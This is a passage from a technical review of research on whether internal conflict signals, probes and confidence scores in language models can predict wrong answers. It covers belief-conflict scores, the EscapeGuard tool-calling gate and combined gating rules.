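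This test is easier than it looks because every question contained a conflict, so the probe only had to identify which kind, not detect whether one was present. The three kinds of question also came from different collections and used different prompts, so the probe could have told them apart by format. The paper reports similar results for three different models, but all three answered questions built in the same way. The token-level results are less open to this objection because they also depend on distinguishing tokens within the same trace, where the prompt is identical.

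### Two answers active at once

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measure competition between answers instead of sources. They were testing whether language models meet an indicator of consciousness proposed by other researchers, and they stress that meeting it would not prove that a model is conscious. Their measure of conflict can be used without taking a position on that question.

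The researchers gave models factual questions together with a false claim. One prompt stated that, according to *Encyclopedia Britannica*, Fiat made the Infiniti QX, and then asked who made it. The correct answer is Nissan. They used only questions that the model answered correctly without the false claim, so it had the knowledge to get them right. The model reasoned in writing before giving its final answer.

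The authors call each candidate answer a "belief" when the model's hidden states encode it. This doesn't mean that the model accepts the answer as true. They measure how strongly a belief is present with a technique called Patchscopes, which uses the model to describe its own hidden states:

1. They record the hidden states while the model reasons about the question.
2. They start a separate run with a neutral prompt in which the model's reply begins "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They replace the hidden state of "x" with a recorded one and let the model continue.
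3. They repeat this with the recorded hidden state inserted at several different layers. If any continuation mentions Nissan, the recorded state scores 1 for Nissan. Otherwise it scores 0.
4. They average these scores over the layers from which they recorded the token's hidden states. The result is φ, the strength of that belief at that token.

For example, if the researchers check 20 layers and can decode "Nissan" from 16 of them, φ is 0.8. They combine the strengths of the two beliefs, φ₁ and φ₂, into a conflict score:

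c = φ₁ · φ₂ · (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|)

The product is large only if both beliefs are strong. The last factor lowers the score if one is much stronger than the other.

| φ₁ | φ₂ | Calculation | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 | 0.090 |

In the first row, both answers are strongly present and c is high. In the second, one answer dominates, and in the third the two are balanced but weak.

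The score for a whole answer is the average of c over its tokens, which can hide a short conflict. In a 100-token answer, five tokens with c = 0.504 and no conflict elsewhere give an average of 0.025, barely higher than the 0.018 from an answer in which one belief dominates throughout, as in the second row. The score also misses beliefs that alternate between tokens. If the hidden states encode only Nissan at one token and only Fiat at the next, c is zero at both.

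### What the belief measure found

As expected, a false claim gained strength relative to the correct answer when the prompt attributed it to *Britannica* instead of an anonymous Reddit post. In 90% of cases, the difference in strength between the two beliefs during the reasoning correctly predicted the model's answer. Counting how often each candidate answer appeared in the written reasoning predicted it in 72.8% of cases.

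The researchers also checked whether Patchscopes gave consistent results. They tried six other prompts in place of the neutral one, and the resulting differences in strength correlated with the originals at 0.94 to 0.99. In a random sample of the descriptions, they estimated that only about 0.3% referred to a candidate without naming it.

In 64% of the cases where the model answered correctly despite the false claim, its hidden states still strongly encoded the false answer during the reasoning. The logits showed no trace of that answer just before the model responded, so a model's final confidence can fail to reflect a competing answer that was present in its activations. But the model was right in these cases, so a gate triggered by every sign of a competing answer in the activations would often interfere when nothing was wrong.

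The researchers then compared answers in the lowest third of conflict scores to those in the highest third. Some prompts told the model to trust the user if there was a conflict, and others told it to trust its own knowledge. The table shows how often the model adopted the false claim.

| Model and instruction | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust the user | 39% | 53% |
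| Llama-3.3-70B, trust your own knowledge | 11% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trust the user | 28% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B, trust your own knowledge | 35% | 30% |

High conflict was associated with closer adherence to the prompt's instruction, whichever answer that instruction favoured. For Llama, the difference between the two instructions was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.039). It was clearer when the researchers included only questions with high conflict under both instructions or low conflict under both (p = 0.003). They could not run the same analysis on Gemma-3-27B because it always adopted the false claim when told to trust the user.

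Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues suggest that models may track internal conflict and use it to regulate their behaviour. This idea resembles conflict-monitoring theory in psychology, which holds that competition between incompatible responses signals a need for stronger control. *PsychoAgent* (2026), a design for AI agents, borrows from this theory, but only as loose guidance for how its controller should weigh competing pressures.

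To test the suggestion, the researchers took questions that Llama had answered correctly and modified its activations by adding hidden states that encoded both answers. This raised the conflict score without changing the written reasoning. The final answer flipped in 10.3% of cases when Llama was told to trust the user, but in only 1.4% when it was told to trust its own knowledge. The researchers argue that the conflict signal made the model defer to the instruction. But Llama adopted the false claim far more often when told to trust the user, so its correct answers under that prompt may already have been closer to flipping. The same intervention could then have flipped more of them, a simpler explanation that doesn't require the model to track conflict.

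### When the measures disagree

The two measures can give opposite results for the same answer. The table applies their definitions to four imaginary cases. For the probe, it shows how GPT-5 should label the probe's training text according to its instructions.

| What happens | Label for training the probe | Belief-based conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls the blue apples red, and "blue" is almost absent from its hidden states | Conflict | Near zero |
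| The model calls them red, and "blue" is nearly as strong as "red" | Conflict | High |
| The model correctly calls them blue, and "red" is nearly as strong | No conflict | High |
| The model hesitates between two dates that it half remembers, with no picture or document | No matching label | High |

The belief-based score is closer to what this field usually means by internal conflict, because it measures incompatible information in the activations themselves. But it has no built-in link to error, as the third case shows, and in the first case the model makes a confident error without any competition the score could detect. The probe's labels are tied to error for two of the three pairings, so the probe may be more useful for catching wrong answers but weaker as evidence that competition caused them.

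The belief-based score would also be harder to use in a live gate. It requires hundreds of insertions for each token, and Llama's answers averaged about 100 tokens, so one answer could need tens of thousands of short extra runs. Tang and colleagues' probe needs only one small calculation per token.

Computing the score also requires naming both candidate answers in advance. In the experiments, the researchers knew the correct answer and had written the false one. A live system might take candidates from a multiple-choice question or a document, or generate them by sampling the model several times. But sampling would fail on the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues described, because every sample gives the same wrong answer. The correct answer might still be active in the hidden states, but the system could not check for it because it would not be among the candidates.

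## Does internal conflict predict a wrong answer?

A gate can use a conflict signal to catch errors only if the signal tends to be stronger when the model is wrong than when it is right. Even a perfect conflict detector might not meet this condition, because a model can detect a contradiction and resolve it correctly, and it can also be wrong when nothing contradicts its answer.

The kinds of conflict that Tang and colleagues study can end either way:

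- **Learned knowledge overrides the image.** The hidden states carry information about the blue apples in the bowl, but the model relies on what it learned about apples and replies that there are none.
- **The model resolves the conflict correctly.** The prompt describes a fire, the photograph shows a calm street, and the model points out that the description is wrong.
- **Misleading text overrides correct knowledge.** The model has learned how a heart attack differs from a cardiac arrest, but the prompt asserts that they are the same and the model goes along with it.

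A gate should act on the answers about the apples and the heart attack, but not the one about the fire. Suppose a user then asks who first taught at a village school. The model never learned the name, so it makes one up. This is also an error, but the model may have no competing answer for a conflict detector to find.

Internal conflict can be common even when a model answers correctly. In tests by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, 64% of the correct answers came with a strong trace of the false answer. If 80% of the wrong answers showed a similar trace of a rival answer, a gate that acted on every such trace would intervene in 80% of the errors but also in 64% of the correct answers.

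Tang and colleagues point out that once a reasoning step relies on the wrong source, later steps may build on it coherently. The conflict may then be detectable only around that step, and a gate that checks for conflict only at the end of the answer could miss it.

### A test with renamed tools

The most direct evidence that conflict predicts error comes from AI agents, which complete tasks by calling tools such as a weather service or a currency converter. The prompt lists each tool's name, purpose and inputs (called arguments). In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the right tool doesn't have the name the model expects.

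They first measured those expectations by removing the tool list, asking the model each question ten times and recording which tool it tried to call. If it named the same weather tool in seven of the ten samples, its preference for that tool had a strength of 0.7. The average strength ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 across six open-weight models.

The researchers then restored the tool list in two versions. In the aligned version, the right tool had the model's preferred name, such as "fetch_weather_info". In the conflicting version, an equivalent tool had an unrelated name, such as "geo_obs_historical", and a reworded description. The model could still answer correctly by reading the list.

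Finally, they trained a probe to tell the two versions apart from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply. They used 1,200 questions and held out 240 for testing. The probe's accuracy was 87.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 85.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B. A second probe did the same for tools whose arguments had new names, and its accuracy was 79.4% and 76.8%, respectively.

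The labels for these probes depended only on whether the tool list matched the model's preference, not on what the model did next. This avoids the main problem with Tang and colleagues' labels, two of which require a false claim. If the score from Qi and colleagues' probe predicts errors, that result is not a consequence of how the labels were defined.

The researchers divided the conflicting inputs alone into five equal groups by the probe's score. The share of wrong calls rose from each group to the next. The table shows the lowest and highest groups and the AUROC for predicting errors from the score.

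| Model and error | Lowest-scoring fifth | Highest-scoring fifth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong tool | 19.6% | 81.2% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, invalid argument name | 8.4% | 35.6% | 0.75 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, wrong tool | 17.8% | 79.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, invalid argument name | 7.2% | 33.8% | 0.74 |

Conflict scores predicted wrong tools with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.88 for all six models, and invalid argument names with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.78. But the scores are far from decisive. Llama chose the right tool for almost a fifth of the inputs with the highest conflict scores and the wrong tool for almost a fifth of those with the lowest.

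### Why the test used only conflicting inputs

A probe could seem to predict errors merely because conflicting inputs are harder. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of 1,000 aligned inputs and 50% of 1,000 conflicting ones, which is close to Llama's performance. A detector that scores every conflicting input 1 and every aligned input 0 would give a 1 to 500 of the 550 errors and 500 of the 1,450 correct answers. It would have a seemingly useful AUROC of 0.78 for predicting errors.

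But the detector gives every conflicting input a score of 1, so its AUROC among those inputs is exactly 0.50. It identifies risky questions but can't predict which ones the model will get wrong. A gate based on it would intervene on all the conflicting inputs, half of which the model would have answered correctly. By testing within this group, Qi and colleagues showed that their score carries information beyond the presence of a conflict.

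That information may largely be the strength of the model's preference. When the researchers grouped conflicting inputs by preference strength instead, Llama chose the wrong tool 18.3% of the time in the weakest fifth and 79.0% in the strongest, almost the same range as when they grouped by the probe's score. With aligned inputs, the rate was about 5% to 6% regardless of preference strength. Measuring the preference takes ten extra samples per question, while the probe needs only the hidden state the model already computes.

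Preference strength, measured without the tool list, is a form of consistency, so the more consistently a model favoured a tool beforehand, the more often it erred when that tool was missing. These errors resemble the confident errors that simple confidence gates let through, but Qi and colleagues do not report how confident the models were in the wrong calls.

They also checked whether the probe was using something other than conflict. Its accuracy fell to about 50% when they shuffled the labels in training and to about 53% when they removed the tool list from the prompt. To test whether the probe merely detected unfamiliar names, they gave tools new names that still fitted the model's preference, such as "retrieve_weather_data". For Llama, the average conflict score was 0.24 with the preferred name, 0.41 with the new but fitting name and 0.81 with the conflicting name. Unfamiliarity therefore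 explains some of the signal but not most of it. The score also still predicted errors among tools whose names had changed by similar amounts.

These controls can't fully exclude other differences between the inputs. As Qi and colleagues acknowledge, that would require changing the strength of a model's preference while leaving the tool list the same, which is hard to do in a trained model.

### Using the signal in a gate

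Qi and colleagues built a gate called EscapeGuard around their probes. If the conflict score P is 0.6 or less, the model runs unchanged. Above 0.6, the gate makes some attention heads focus more on the tool list by adding this amount to their raw attention scores for tool names and descriptions:

1.8 × (P − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6)

At P = 0.8, the gate adds 0.9, which multiplies the weight of those tokens relative to the others by e^0.9, or about 2.5. Once the model has chosen a tool, a second gate does the same for the description of that tool's arguments.

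EscapeGuard reduced the rate of wrong tool choices by 4.3 to 14.7 percentage points across six models and six benchmarks. The reduction was much larger when the right tool had an unexpected name. In that case, Llama's error rate fell from 50.4% to 8.6%. Five earlier methods lowered error rates with the original names but raised them with the unexpected ones, apparently because the methods strengthened the preferences that caused the errors.

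On a separate set of 240 questions, Llama initially chose the wrong tool 103 times. With EscapeGuard, it made 15 errors, including four on questions it had previously answered correctly. EscapeGuard therefore turned about 3% of the 137 correct choices into errors.

Most of the benefit came from directing extra attention to the tool list, rather than from the gate that decides when to do so. Averaged over the two main models and four benchmarks, the models chose the wrong tool about 19% of the time with no intervention, 11.2% with the extra attention on every input, and 8.3% when the gate restricted it to high-conflict inputs. The extra attention is usually harmless, so a poor gate does little harm here. A poor gate could do much more harm if the intervention withheld the answer.

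In another test, Qi and colleagues gave the models 348 tasks for which no listed tool was suitable, so any call was wrong. Llama made a call in 41.3% of them without EscapeGuard and 29.6% with it. The gate fired on 58% of the tasks. Without EscapeGuard, Llama's error rate was 47.9% on those tasks and 32.2% on the rest, so about a third of its errors occurred where the gate did not fire. The gate also fired on about half of the tasks that Llama had handled correctly without EscapeGuard.

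The underlying problem also occurs in larger models. Replacing the right tool with an equivalent under another name raised the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a wrong tool from 3.9% to 19.6%. The researchers ran the model without extended reasoning.

### When a probe moves to another task

Qi and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kind of conflict. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* reports the results of using a conflict probe to detect hallucinations in general and a hallucination probe to detect conflict.

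The first test used conflict probes trained on Llama-3-8B with passages that either supported or contradicted the model's parametric knowledge. Llama then processed questions with answers from three hallucination datasets, and the test measured whether the probes flagged the hallucinated answers. The AUROC stayed close to 0.5 throughout the network. Accuracy reached about 65% at a few layers near the beginning and end but dropped between layers 15 and 25, where the same probes had been best at detecting conflict.

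The reverse test checked whether hallucination probes trained on Falcon-7B's trivia answers could detect contradictory passages. The probe on output logits performed near chance, and the probes on activations did little better, peaking at about 0.55 in two of the middle layers.

Neither test is strong. In the first, Llama only read hallucinated answers that other models had written, so the test was whether a false answer in the prompt would set off the conflict probe. That should happen only if Llama knew the correct answer, which the researchers assumed but did not check. In the reverse test, the hallucination probes were weak even at detecting hallucinations. The version that read output logits had an AUROC of only 0.655 on trivia questions. The researchers also tested just one model in each direction.

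Even if the results hold up, they are compatible with those of Qi and colleagues, because a probe can predict errors caused by the kind of conflict it was trained on without predicting other errors.

### Errors without a competing answer

One reason for poor transfer may be that many errors involve no conflict. *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) describes a learned fact as a basin, a region of hidden states towards which the model's computation tends to move. In a conflict, the prompt pulls the hidden state away from the basin of the learned answer. If the model never learned the fact, there is no basin for the correct answer, but the model may still give a specific answer with high confidence.

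To control exactly what a model knew, they taught Qwen2.5-3B 1,600 invented identifiers, each with its own five-digit code. They stored the codes in a small set of extra weights, which they could switch off. They then tested both kinds of failure:

- **Conflict.** The prompt gave a different code from the one the model had memorised. The model produced the memorised first digit about 77% of the time, but by the fifth digit its accuracy was close to chance. The entropy of its digit probabilities stayed flat, so its confidence gave no warning.
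- **Missing knowledge.** The prompt asked about an identifier that the model had never seen. With the extra weights off, the model declined to answer. With them on, it invented a code, sometimes with almost no uncertainty.

The conflict test also shows that a model's answer can match neither its memory nor the prompt. In this version of the experiment, the model had learned the codes so thoroughly that it ignored codes in the prompt, even when the prompt was its only source. Yet a contradictory code still disrupted its recall, so many of its answers would have matched neither source.

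Liang and colleagues then measured the distance from the hidden state to the nearest memorised basin. This distance perfectly separated correct recall from invented codes, and they report that the separation also held when they asked the unmodified model ordinary factual questions. However, the distance does not measure conflict. A large distance indicates that the model has recalled nothing, whereas a conflict requires at least one learned answer for the prompt to contradict. A system meant to catch both kinds of error might therefore need two signals.

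The two cases may also be harder to separate than the theory implies. In a two-dimensional map of the hidden states for 60 unseen identifiers, 31 ended up in the basin of a memorised code, and the model was more confident on these than on the other 29. A model can thus reach a stored answer to a different question, and its hidden state then looks more like recall, with no sign of competition.

Liang and colleagues predict that as models get larger, they will give a larger share of their invented answers with maximum confidence. Their formula for this share is C = exp(−c/Δ), where c is a constant and Δ is the average gap between the two highest logits, which they say grows with the cube root of the model's size. If C is 20% for one model, a model eight times as large would have twice the gap and a C of about 45%. The total number of errors could still fall, but if the prediction is right,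 a larger share of the remaining errors would be confident ones that we would not expect a conflict signal to catch.

*Hallucination Basins* (2026) uses the same picture but gives false answers basins of their own. Simple factual questions tend to produce a single basin, while questions about common misconceptions produce several, each for a different confident answer. If this is right, a conflict signal is more likely to appear for misconceptions than for simple facts.

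Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, also found that errors on these two kinds of question look different inside the model. They sorted the internal features of Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, into 270 groups that tend to be active on similar tasks, and gave each group a description. They then compared activity during true and false answers:

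- **Misconceptions.** On TruthfulQA, groups associated with looking up facts were more active during false answers, and groups associated with checking claims were more active during true ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved a tempting association and failed to check it.
- **Direct factual questions.** On NQ-Open, a set of questions without misleading premises, false answers went with weaker coordination between groups that retrieve facts.

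The group that Sun and colleagues call "Country Identification" was more active during false answers on TruthfulQA but more active during true answers on NQ-Open, by nearly the same amount. A detector that treated its activity as a sign of error would work on TruthfulQA but would tend to flag true answers on NQ-Open.

Neither pattern directly measures conflict. An unchecked association might compete with a correct answer, or it might be the only answer the model retrieves. The descriptions of the groups are also interpretations, although changing a group's activity generally changed the output in the expected direction. A detector that combined many of these patterns averaged an AUROC of 0.681 across six datasets on Gemma2-2B and 0.840 on the larger Gemma2-9B, so a method that works well on one model may be much weaker on another.

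### Errors that look like correct recall

Sceptics argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training data. This association helps a model answer correctly when asked where he studied, but it can also lead the model to say he was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu.

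The researchers tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 factual questions built from Wikidata, a public database. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention heads from carrying information about the subject, such as "Barack Obama", to the position where the model produced its answer. They classified the error as associated with the subject if this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

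| Llama-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of existing detectors, against correct answers | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Share refused after training the model to refuse such errors | 33% | 82% |

Existing detectors worked well when the model was guessing but poorly when it relied on a strong association. The sorting method may explain part of this difference, because it classed errors as associated only if they depended on the subject as correct answers do. But the hidden states for the subject also had nearly the same average magnitude in associated errors and correct answers, while those in unassociated errors were up to about 5% smaller.

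Associated errors made up about 29% of the errors on subjects with the most Wikipedia page views but only about 1% on those with the fewest. A test of mostly obscure facts could therefore make a detector look better than it would be on the subjects people ask about most.

Tan and colleagues' probes did better on self-consistent errors, but these may overlap only partly with associated ones.

The findings of Cheang and colleagues are stronger evidence against general error detectors than against conflict signals. If a model recalls both "Chicago" and "Honolulu", a measure of competition might reveal the error even though the recall of "Chicago" looks normal. But if it recalls only "Chicago", there is no competition to measure. How many such errors a conflict gate could catch depends on which case is more common, which is an open question.

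### Which errors should produce a conflict signal?

A conflict signal should generally appear only if information that contradicts the wrong answer is active in the model. The table applies this rule to the main types of error. A "yes" means that a signal is likely, but current probes may not detect it, and it may look the same as the signal from a conflict that the model resolves correctly.

| Type of error | Example | Should a conflict signal appear? |
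|---|---|---|
| Learned knowledge overrides an image | The model calls blue apples red | Yes, if information about the blue is active, though the signal can be faint |
| Misleading text overrides learned knowledge | The model accepts that a heart attack is a cardiac arrest | Yes, if the model had learned the difference and recalls it |
| The model follows the wrong document | Two documents give different dates, and the model picks the wrong one | Yes, but the signal does not show which document is right |
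| A habit overrides the prompt | An agent calls a tool by a familiar name that is not on the list | Yes. Qi and colleagues found that a stronger signal went with more errors |
| An association replaces a fact | The model says that Obama was born in Chicago | Only if "Honolulu" is also active |
| The model learned a falsehood | It repeats a misconception and never learned the truth | No, unless the prompt contradicts it |
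| The model never learned the fact | It invents a code for an unknown identifier | Usually not, unless several guesses compete. Distance from known facts may be a better signal |
| The model makes a slip in its reasoning | It drops a minus sign | Only if the correct result is also active |

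## How can conflict and confidence be combined?

Confidence scores miss errors that a model makes with high confidence, and a conflict signal also flags many correct answers, so a gate that uses both might work better than one that uses either alone. Combining them is awkward because low confidence is normally the warning sign, but a gate for confident errors has to act on high-confidence answers.

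### Four rules

Let q be the model's confidence in an answer and k a conflict score, both between 0 and 1. Developers could combine them in at least four ways:

1. **Both high.** Intervene if q ≥ t₁ and k ≥ t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are thresholds.
2. **Weighted sum.** Compute R = w·k + (1 − w)(1 − q) and intervene if R ≥ t. The weight w sets how much conflict counts relative to low confidence.
3. **Trained classifier.** Collect answers labelled right or wrong, fit p = σ(b + w₁q + w₂k + w₃qk), and intervene if p, the estimated chance of error, is high enough. The last term allows conflict to count for more when confidence is high.
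4. **Confident-only probe.** Discard every answer with q < t₁, then fit p = σ(w·h + b) to separate right from wrong among the rest, using the hidden state h. Intervene if q ≥ t₁ and p is high enough.

The table applies the first two rules to four imaginary answers. The both-high rule uses thresholds of 0.75 for confidence and 0.5 for conflict. The weighted sum uses w = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4.

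| Confidence | Conflict | Both high | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.95) | High (0.8) | Intervene | R = 0.425: intervene |
| High (0.95) | Low (0.1) | Leave alone | R = 0.075: leave alone |
| Low (0.40) | High (0.8) | Leave alone | R = 0.700: intervene |
| Low (0.40) | Low (0.1) | Leave alone | R = 0.350: leave alone |

The weighted sum requires more conflict to flag a confident answer than a doubtful one. At 95% confidence, k must reach 0.75 before the gate fires, but at 40% confidence, 0.2 is enough. A confident error with a conflict score of 0.6 would therefore get past the weighted sum but not the both-high rule. Raising the threshold for R to 0.5 would make the gate miss the confident answer in the first row while still firing on the doubtful one in the third. Giving priority to doubtful answers is reasonable for catching errors in general, but not for catching confident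 errors.

Developers could reverse the sign and use R = 0.5k + 0.5q. With a threshold of 0.7, this formula gives the same four decisions as the both-high rule. But higher confidence then lowers the conflict score needed to trigger the gate, from 0.6 at 80% confidence to 0.4 at 100%.

Both rules let through confident errors that involve little conflict, such as invented names, and fire on some correct answers that involve a lot.

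A trained classifier can learn how to weight each signal, but it can't distinguish two answers with the same q and k. The confident-only probe doesn't have this limit because it reads the whole hidden state. It might catch an error that involves no competing answer, though nobody may know what it has detected. Li, Zhang and colleagues used this kind of probe in their gate.

### What does an internal signal add?

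An internal signal requires access to activations and usually labelled training data, so it should provide information that developers can't get from signals that are easier to obtain. Sometimes the easier signals are very weak. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's verbal confidence averaged about 99% and predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.529 on trivia and 0.519 on school mathematics. Sampling the model five times and checking whether its answers agreed predicted correctness considerably better on both.

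Even that check fails on errors that recur in every sample. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, looked for them in answers to FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Among confident answers, a probe predicted which were wrong much better than the model's token probabilities or its own true-or-false judgement of the answer:

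| Model | Best single cheap signal | Cheap signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.755 |

These AUROCs overstate what the probe learned from the models' computations. In a pilot with Qwen, a probe on a version with random weights still reached 0.625 over all answers, presumably from surface features of the text. The probes on trained models also lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC when Wang moved them between FinQA and another set of financial questions.

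This is close to a test of the confident-only probe, except that Wang trained on all answers and selected the confident ones only for evaluation. Training on confident answers alone might help, but it leaves fewer examples. Llama gave only 329 confident wrong answers to 6,114 questions.

The probe detected errors, not conflict. It did well on arithmetic slips and wrong signs, which need not involve two competing answers.

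Wang also trained a classifier on the probe's score together with the low-compute signals. Over all FinQA answers, this raised the AUROC by 0.008 to 0.028 compared with the probe alone. But combining signals can also make confident errors harder to catch. Another experiment compared two policies for choosing which 20% of a model's answers human reviewers would check. One policy chose the answers that the probe rated worst. The other first chose some answers with poor low-compute signals, then used the probe to choose the rest. For Llama, this two-stage policy caught slightly more errors overall (40% against 38%) but far fewer of the confident ones (16% against 26%), because four-fifths of the checks went to visibly doubtful answers. A weighted sum that counts low confidence as a warning is also biased toward such answers.

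The value of an internal signal also depends on what it competes against. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much stronger baseline from the prompt, the text of the answer, token probabilities, agreement between samples and other features. They then measured the gain from adding hidden states:

Δ = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

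In one task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to recall the official identifiers of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques. A probe on Qwen's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.944 by itself, but adding it to the baseline raised the baseline's AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.991. The gain for Llama was 0.004. The probe added little because the label depended only on whether an identifier existed, and the identifier's text alone was nearly enough to predict that.

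On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were larger, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama usually explained its choice, and when Li, Ma and Wang let the baseline use the explanation too, Llama's gain shrank to 0.039. A weak baseline can thus make hidden states look more valuable than they are. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small effect. When predicting correctness, hidden states improved accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which included a category for the question's difficulty.

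### A signal that evaluates the finished answer

Some of a model's information about its answer may appear only after it has finished writing. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person who can't recall a name may blurt out the wrong one, then recognise the mistake.

The researchers, from the same Google DeepMind group that studied abstention, tested this on Gemma 3 27B with 7,227 TriviaQA questions. The experiment had three steps:

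1. The model answered each question and stated its confidence.
2. In a new prompt, the model saw the question and its own answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct.
3. It then gave a second answer, which could repeat or replace the first.

They read the hidden state at the line break immediately after the answer in the second step. A token's hidden state can depend only on the text up to that token, so this one reflects the question and the answer but not the later request to check them.

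A probe on this hidden state predicted whether Gemma would accept or reject its answer with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of token probability, verbal confidence and whether the answer was correct reached 0.908. The gap was wider among wrong answers alone, where the probe reached 0.958 and the combination 0.715. The hidden state therefore contained information about Gemma's verdict that its stated confidence did not.

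But these figures measure how well the model's verdict can be predicted, not whether the answer is wrong, and the verdict was often mistaken. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it would initially get about 755 right and 245 wrong. A gate that acted whenever Gemma rejected its answer would act on about 78 wrong answers and 15 correct ones. The other 167 errors would pass. The wrong answers Gemma accepted tended to have higher verbal confidence than the wrong answers it rejected.

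Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects the verdict. When they scrambled the model's representation of the answer, the model lost almost all its ability to detect errors. Restoring only the layer-30 hidden state at the line break recovered about three-quarters of that ability. Removing that hidden state from an otherwise intact run made no difference, apparently because the answer's last token carries much of the same information.

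A gate that rewrites answers must also predict which errors the model can fix. Gemma's second attempts raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%, but when it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time. Across 856 such replacements, the probe predicted which would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's outward signals did no better than chance (0.475). Gemma's result is too weak to rely on in a gate, although the corresponding AUROC for Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.774.

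This signal evaluates the answer and is not a conflict signal. The researchers suggest that the evaluation can make another answer more likely than the one the model gave, which would be a form of competition. But they did not measure how strongly any rival answer was active, so a high error score could equally mean that the answer looks wrong and the model has no better one.

### Difficult questions or wrong answers?

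A probe may predict errors just by recognising difficult questions, and not by telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. For each attempt at a short logic puzzle, a probe used the model's hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The test kept only attempts that had not stated an answer by that point. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability.

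Most of that advantage disappeared on a second set of 1,164 puzzles when Kirin added facts about the question to the baseline, such as its length and the number of logical steps it required. The baseline then reached 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The interval includes zero, so the gain could be real but isn't established. The baseline also had a slight advantage because it included which option was correct.

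Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that differences in question difficulty could not affect the result. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. The hidden states therefore contained information about the particular attempt.

The signal may not be found only in the model's internal activations. A simple classifier that used the words and word fragments in the same text picked the correct answer in 75% of the pairs. Much of the signal also seems to reflect which attempt will reach its answer first. The probe did well when that was the wrong attempt, but no better than chance otherwise. On school mathematics problems, the probe picked the correct answer in 53% of pairs, too close to chance to count as a success.

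Using probe scores to decide when to abstain raised accuracy on the accepted answers by 4.2 percentage points at 70% coverage. But when several finished samples were available, the early probe added nothing measurable beyond the agreement among them. A gate that can use repeated sampling may need an internal signal only to catch errors that all the samples share.

### Separate estimates for each source

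Even a perfect conflict score would not show which source is right. A system that retrieves documents could instead estimate the reliability of two answers, one from parametric knowledge and one from the documents. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, built such a system, called SABER. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the question alone, and SABER records a hidden state, h.
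2. The model writes three lines of reasoning from parametric knowledge and three from the retrieved document.
3. The model evaluates each line of reasoning. SABER records the hidden states during these evaluations and averages them for each source, which gives h_P for parametric knowledge and h_D for the document.
4. Two small trained predictors each take all three vectors. One estimates p_P, the chance that the answer from parametric knowledge is correct, and the other p_D, the chance that the answer from the document is.

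The two estimates need not add up to 1, since both answers may be right or both wrong. SABER compares each with a threshold, normally 0.5:

| Parametric answer | Document answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Unreliable | Give the parametric answer |
| Unreliable | Reliable | Give the document answer |
| Reliable | Reliable | Give the one with the higher estimate |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | Say "I don't know", or give the one with the higher estimate if the system must answer |

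To train the predictors, Zhu and colleagues had each of four small models answer about 69,000 questions both ways and recorded which answers were correct. Many of the questions came with documents that contradicted the truth or the model's knowledge.

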